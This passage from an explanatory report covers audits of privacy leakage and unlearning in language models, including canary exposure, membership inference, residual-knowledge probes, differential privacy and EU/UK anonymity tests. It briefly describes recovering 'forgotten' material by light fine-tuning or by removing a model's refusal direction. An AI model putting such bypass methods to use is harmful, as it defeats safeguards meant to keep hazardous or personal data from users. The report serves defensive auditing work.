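The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean trials. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. Likewise, if HHS had checked 300 of its 13,089 machine-redacted pages and found no missed names, about 130 pages could still have contained one.

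The trials have to be independent. If the 300 trials are 100 questions about each of three people, the auditor has tested only three people. Even if all three results are clean, the chatbot could still expose up to 63% of the people it knows about. The trials also have to resemble the attack that matters. A limit based on plain questions doesn't apply to an adversary who looks for the wording that works best.

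Getting every answer wrong can be suspicious. With 300 invented prizes, each in one of sixteen lockers, random guessing would get about 19 right. If the chatbot always names a locker but gets none right, it is probably avoiding the correct lockers, which also leaks information.

### Canary exposure

A model can memorise a canary without ever producing it in a test. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) introduced a measure called exposure that can detect this. The auditor picks a format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine digits, and draws one number at random to put in the training data. After training, the auditor ranks all possible numbers by the probability that the model gives them. The exposure is

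log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, so a canary ranked first has the maximum exposure of 29.9 bits. If the model had never seen the canary, the canary would be equally likely to appear anywhere on the list, so its exposure would be under 1 bit half of the time and would reach 10 bits only about once in a thousand tries.

In the original experiment, a small model trained on financial news ranked its canary, 281265017, first out of the billion possible numbers. It gave the canary about fifteen times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. But the most likely first digit was 0, so always choosing the most likely next digit would not have produced the canary. In another test, the researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to the news articles. When they typed in the first two to four digits,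 the model supplied the rest.

Ranking a billion candidates is slow, so auditors usually estimate exposure from a sample. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models* (2026) compares each canary with 256 new alternatives. A sample of this size can't distinguish exposures above about 8 bits, because a strongly memorised canary ranks above every alternative. To estimate higher exposures, *The Secret Sharer* fits a curve to the candidates' scores and extrapolates from it, so the estimate is only as good as the curve's fit at its extreme end.

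Auditing with canaries that resemble nothing else in the data estimates roughly worst-case leakage, while using ordinary-looking ones gives an estimate closer to the average. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) generates canaries automatically by sampling from a language model at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more common. Among models fine-tuned through small added matrices, those with larger matrices memorised the more random canaries best, so no single type of canary suits every model.

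The same work describes an audit for synthetic data, meaning text that a fine-tuned model generates for release in place of real records. The auditor trains a new model on the synthetic text and tests whether it contains information about the canaries. The new model was not trained on the original records, so any such information must have come through the synthetic text.

How much an exposure score reveals depends on the number of candidates. An exposure of 4 bits identifies one locker out of sixteen, but it still leaves more than 60 million possible nine-digit numbers. An audit should therefore report the size of the candidate list with each exposure result.

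### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tests whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The simplest version flags texts that the model gives an unusually high probability. Auditors like the method because it doesn't require planting secrets in the training data, and researchers often use it to check unlearning.

Membership inference, which tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, works poorly on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Training sets are huge and a model usually sees each text only once, so a single text leaves little trace. Texts inside and outside the training data also overlap so much that it's hard to separate them. A better attack might overcome the first problem, but not the second. If a news report was left out of the training data but a near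 copy was included, it isn't clear whether the report should count as part of the training data.

Some membership inference attacks appeared to succeed because the tests were badly chosen. Researchers often collected the two groups of texts after a model's release, for example by using older texts as members and newer ones as non-members. In *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, Meeus and colleagues (2024) examined six such datasets with a classifier that used only word counts and no output from the model, and found strong differences between the groups in every dataset. An attack could therefore have succeeded by recognising the period or subject of a text.

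In stronger membership inference attacks, the auditor trains many reference models, some with the text and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested this on models with up to a billion weights. The attack easily beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

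Pooling many texts makes it easier to detect whether a model trained on them. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) combined weak signals from separate paragraphs to judge whole documents and collections. Suppose that paragraphs the model trained on score higher than other paragraphs by only a tenth of a standard deviation on average. The AUC for a single paragraph is then 0.53, barely above chance. Averaging 1,000 independent paragraphs leaves the difference the same but shrinks the noise by a factor of about 32, which raises the AUC to 0.99. A publisher may therefore be able to show that a model trained on its archive, even though nobody can show it for one article.

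In an audit of removal, a failed membership attack on a single text is weak evidence that the text was removed, because the attack often fails on texts that developers know they used in training. A successful attack shows that the text influenced the model, but not that the model can output any fact in it. Even after the developer has removed every trace of the text, the model can still output a fact from it if other training texts contained the same fact.

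### Comparing a model before and after unlearning

Goel and colleagues' audit looks for what the original and unlearned models have in common. Let Y be 1 if a text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. The audit uses partial information decomposition to split the information about Y in the two models' hidden states into four parts.

Redundant information is available from either model alone. Unique information is available from only one of them. Synergistic information requires both, as a witness's code number and its key do. The parts add up as follows:

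I(Y; old) = unique to old + redundant

I(Y; new) = unique to new + redundant

I(Y; old, new) = unique to old + unique to new + redundant + synergistic

Goel and colleagues call the redundant part residual knowledge, and the part unique to the old model unlearned knowledge. There are only three equations for four unknown parts, so they need a separate way to measure one of them. They train two simple probes, one on each model's final hidden states, to predict Y while giving the same answers as each other. The redundant information is

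H(Y) − ½ (error of old probe + error of new probe),

with the errors measured in bits and made as small as the agreement allows.

They applied this to TOFU's invented authors and to MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material. The table gives their results in bits for a Llama model with eight billion weights. Gradient ascent penalises the model for correctly predicting the forget set, and gradient difference also trains it on the material it should retain.

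| Method | Unlearned, TOFU | Residual, TOFU | Sum, TOFU | Residual, MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.09 |

A reference model retrained on TOFU without the authors in the forget set had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. Two other model families gave similar results.

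The first equation implies that unlearned and residual knowledge should add up to whatever the old model revealed. Every method started from the same old model, so the sum should be the same in every row, but it rises from 0.63 to 0.89. The order of the methods may still be right, but the individual figures are hard to trust as measurements in bits.

Residual knowledge predicted which models were easy to attack. Goel and colleagues tried to restore the forgotten material by fine-tuning the models on a few harmless examples or by removing the direction associated with refusal. Across the three model families, residual knowledge correlated with the success of fine-tuning at 0.60 to 0.71 and with the success of removing the refusal direction at 0.45 to 0.56. A membership inference score correlated less strongly with both, at 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44. Even at 0.71, residual knowledge leaves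 about half of the variation in attack success unexplained, so measuring it can't replace running the attacks.

The method also can't certify removal. Goel and colleagues suggest that a score near zero could serve as a certificate, but they also say their estimate is a lower bound, so the true amount may be higher. A high score is a good reason to reject a model, but a low one may only mean that simple probes on the last layer missed something. The score also leaves out synergistic information, which someone who kept the old model could use.

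### Knowledge or topic

The probes predict only whether a text belongs to the forget set. In TOFU, that set consists of questions about certain invented authors. The hidden states retain the words of a question, so a probe could identify the topic from the authors' names and get the label right even if the model knew nothing about them.

The retrained model is good evidence against this explanation. It received the same questions, so if recognising the topic were enough, its score should have been high too. But it is the only control in the study that addresses the problem. RMU's low score is also puzzling, because RMU pushes the hidden states for forbidden texts towards a single point, which should make those texts easier to tell apart from others. Reisizadeh and colleagues' generative probes also recovered a good deal of hazardous biology from RMU's hidden states.

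Two simple controls would help. One is a classifier that is given only the words of the questions, like the one Meeus and colleagues used. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy may come from the wording of the questions. The other is to assign authors to a fake forget set at random and test the probe on authors it wasn't trained on. It should do no better than chance.

A more convincing test would train the probe to predict the answer itself. The auditor teaches the model 300 invented prizes, each assigned at random to one of sixteen lockers, and then has the model unlearn them. The auditor trains the probe on some of the prizes and tests it on the rest. The wording of a question gives no clue to the locker, so recognising the topic can't help. If the probe predicts the right locker clearly more than one time in sixteen, the model has kept the information.

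Goel and colleagues also use their probes as a safeguard. The model declines to answer a question when the probes on both the old and new versions confidently classify it as part of the forget set. This raised RMU's score for resembling a retrained model from 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. But the operator has to run the old model on every question, which means keeping and protecting a model that contains everything the new one was meant to forget.

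### What differential privacy proves

A failed attack shows only that this attack failed. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. It applies to a process that uses chance, such as training a model with added noise. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record, and let O be any set of possible results. The process M is differentially private if

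Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

The result is almost as likely without any particular person's record as with it. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a small extra allowance.

Suppose an adversary thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. With δ at zero and ε at 1, the adversary can't become more than 73% sure after studying the model, whatever else they know. With ε at 8, the limit is 99.97%, which is hardly any protection.

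Differential privacy limits the influence of a single record, but a fact can appear in many records. If 100 staff emails mention that the prize is in locker 11, deleting one of them barely affects what the chatbot learns. For 100 records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(100ε). Even with ε at 0.1, that allows a result to be about 22,000 times as likely with the emails as without them. The chatbot could name the locker to every visitor without breaking the guarantee for any single email. A developer can count everything one person wrote as a single record, but other people may have written about the same thing. For hazardous knowledge that appears in thousands of papers, a differential privacy guarantee is almost no evidence about whether the model has it.

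An audit can disprove a claim of differential privacy. Suppose an attack flags 20% of the canaries in the training data and 1% of those left out. The ratio of these rates is 20, so if δ is zero, ε is at least ln 20, or about 3, ignoring sampling error. A developer who claimed an ε of 1 has therefore made a mistake. If the attack had found nothing, the claim might be true or the attack might be weak. Confirming the claim requires both a correct proof and a correct program.

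### Legal tests of anonymity

Privacy law sets a less strict standard than zero leakage. EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous data, and data can count as anonymous if the chance of identifying someone is insignificant in practice. Guidance from 2014 listed three risks to check: singling out, linkability and inference.

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, adopted a draft update, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The guidelines turn the three risks into tests. The table gives the law firm William Fry's summary of the second test.

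| Risk | Test in the 2026 draft | The data pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person |
| Linkability | No Linkage | Nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to the same person's record in another dataset |
| Inference | No Inference | Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person |

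Data that pass all three tests count as anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis, because a unique record may still be impossible to connect to anyone. The EDPB took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

The inference test can catch leaks from totals. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 in all. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team together earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

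General knowledge doesn't count as a leak. If a survey shows that green is a popular colour, a reader may conclude that Connor likes green, but that conclusion doesn't depend on Connor's own answer. If it's unclear whether a conclusion depends on someone's data, the EDPB suggests repeating the process without that person's record. If the conclusion is equally easy to draw, it came from other people's data. Differential privacy uses the same comparison but sets a numerical limit on the difference.

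The draft supports several steps of the audit. It assumes that an adversary may use knowledge of the anonymisation method. It counts identifying even one person in a large dataset as a successful attack if the attacker can be confident enough in the result. A salary estimate that happens to be right for one unknown employee doesn't qualify. An attacker who can tell good guesses from bad ones is therefore more dangerous, and the agents in *AgentDoxx* could do this using their confidence ratings. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody will want to try, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper and faster.

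Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes the adversary as a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person who uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know the target. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* lists AI chatbots among the intruder's tools. For valuable data, the auditor should also consider specialists and criminals. An organisation can run the motivated intruder test itself or hire outsiders, who may know of sources its staff have missed.

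The ICO doesn't treat an educated guess as a disclosure, even if it is right. A release that raises the chance of a correct guess from one in eight to one in two leaks 2 bits of information, but the ICO may still consider it anonymous. Its guidance has been under review since a new data act became law in June 2025.

Whether coded data are personal can also depend on who holds them. *EDPS v SRB* concerned comments from former shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, had replaced the names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without telling the writers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that coded data are not personal data for everyone in every case, according to its *Press Release No 107/25* (2025). If Deloitte had no realistic way to identify the writers, the comments could be anonymous for Deloitte.

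The court separately considered the agency's duty to inform people about the recipients of their data. It judged that duty from the agency's point of view when the agency collected the comments and knew who had written them. An organisation therefore can't avoid the duty by coding the data before passing them on. Like an audit of bits, an audit for this purpose has to name each recipient and the auxiliary information that recipient could obtain.

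In *Opinion 28/2024*, the EDPB (2024) rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data from it, or obtaining that data through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data, not just on average. Regulators should also consider people with direct access to the model, so a filter on its answers is not enough to show anonymity. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use. The EDPB also notes that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only.

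These legal tests all protect people's privacy. Instructions for growing a pathogen don't identify anyone, so a model could pass every test and still give them out. A developer who wants to withhold such knowledge has to decide before the audit starts how much leakage is acceptable.
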